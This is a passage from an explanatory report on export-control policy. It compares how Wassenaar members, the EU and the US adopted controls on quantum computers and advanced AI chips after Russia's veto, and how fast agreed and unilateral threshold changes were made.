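Many of them have instead adopted the blocked controls under their own laws, an approach that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes. France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024, and Britain introduced similar controls in March. In September 2024 the US followed with BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, which requires a licence to export the new items anywhere except to countries that BIS finds have equivalent controls. Each state can still change its own list alone, but a partner that drops a control would lose the exemption,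 which gives it a reason to keep the control.

The European Union moved more slowly. In May 2024 its trade ministers backed further work on adopting controls that Russia had blocked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The European Commission added such controls to the EU list on 8 September 2025. This was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025).

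The partners have probably not accepted the American rating for AI chips. BIS said in 2023 that it planned to submit its new chip categories to Wassenaar, but the members are not known to have adopted them. The 2024 rule covers quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and the technology for an advanced type of transistor, but its list of matched controls includes neither 3A090 nor 4A090. The EU's additions include "advanced computing circuits", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). This is the closest known parallel, but the similar category name doesn't show that the EU also adopted TPP and its thresholds.

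The partners have had less need for a chip rating of their own, since the American rule already applies to most advanced chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. Adopting the American rule would mainly require their own officials to enforce it, and would tie them to a number that Washington could change at short notice.

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a diplomatic source in Vienna told The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) that it had never applied to join. According to the newspaper, China's technology is making the members' list less relevant, but the US and Japan might strongly oppose admitting China. Russia's record as a member gives the others another reason for caution, because a rival inside a consensus body can block any new control aimed at it.

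China played a small part in the old computer controls. The 2006 American rule required exporters to report the number of an end-user certificate, a document in which the Chinese government vouches for the buyer. The certificates did not resolve Washington's concerns. GAO had found in 2002 that the US could not check how buyers used many of the computers it exported to China.

### Speed compared with the chip rules

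The table sets two agreed changes beside two that the US made alone.

| Change | Problem public by | Decision | In force in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted TeraFLOPS replaces MTOPS | 1999 | December 2005 | April 2006 |
| Agreed level raised to 190,000 MTOPS | January 2002 | December 2002 | December 2003 |
| Interconnect condition dropped for AI chips | November 2022 | October 2023 | November 2023 |
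| H20 restricted | November 2023 | April 2025 | Same day |

The US put its own decisions into force much faster, but it did not always reach them faster. It took about 17 months to act on the H20 after the chip's specifications became public, while the Wassenaar members took 11 months to accept a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS. A state acting alone still has to decide what it wants, and that was often the slowest part of an agreed change too.

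The slower process also produced better explanations. BIS published its reasons for the 0.75 limit and for both weights, including the benchmarks and types of machine it had considered, but gave no technical reason for the 21,000 TPP limit of January 2026. Having to convince 39 other governments probably encouraged BIS to explain the 0.75 limit and the weights more fully.

However, the agreed computer limits in the table all rose. Each increase let the members' own companies sell more, so few governments had a reason to object. The US chip rules have mostly become stricter, and their main threshold of 4,800 TPP has stayed the same since October 2022 while chips have become several times faster. CSIS estimates that Wassenaar takes up to three years to add a new technology to its list, which is a better guide than these increases to how quickly it could tighten a rating. The H20 went on sale,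 came under control and became licensable again in less than two years.
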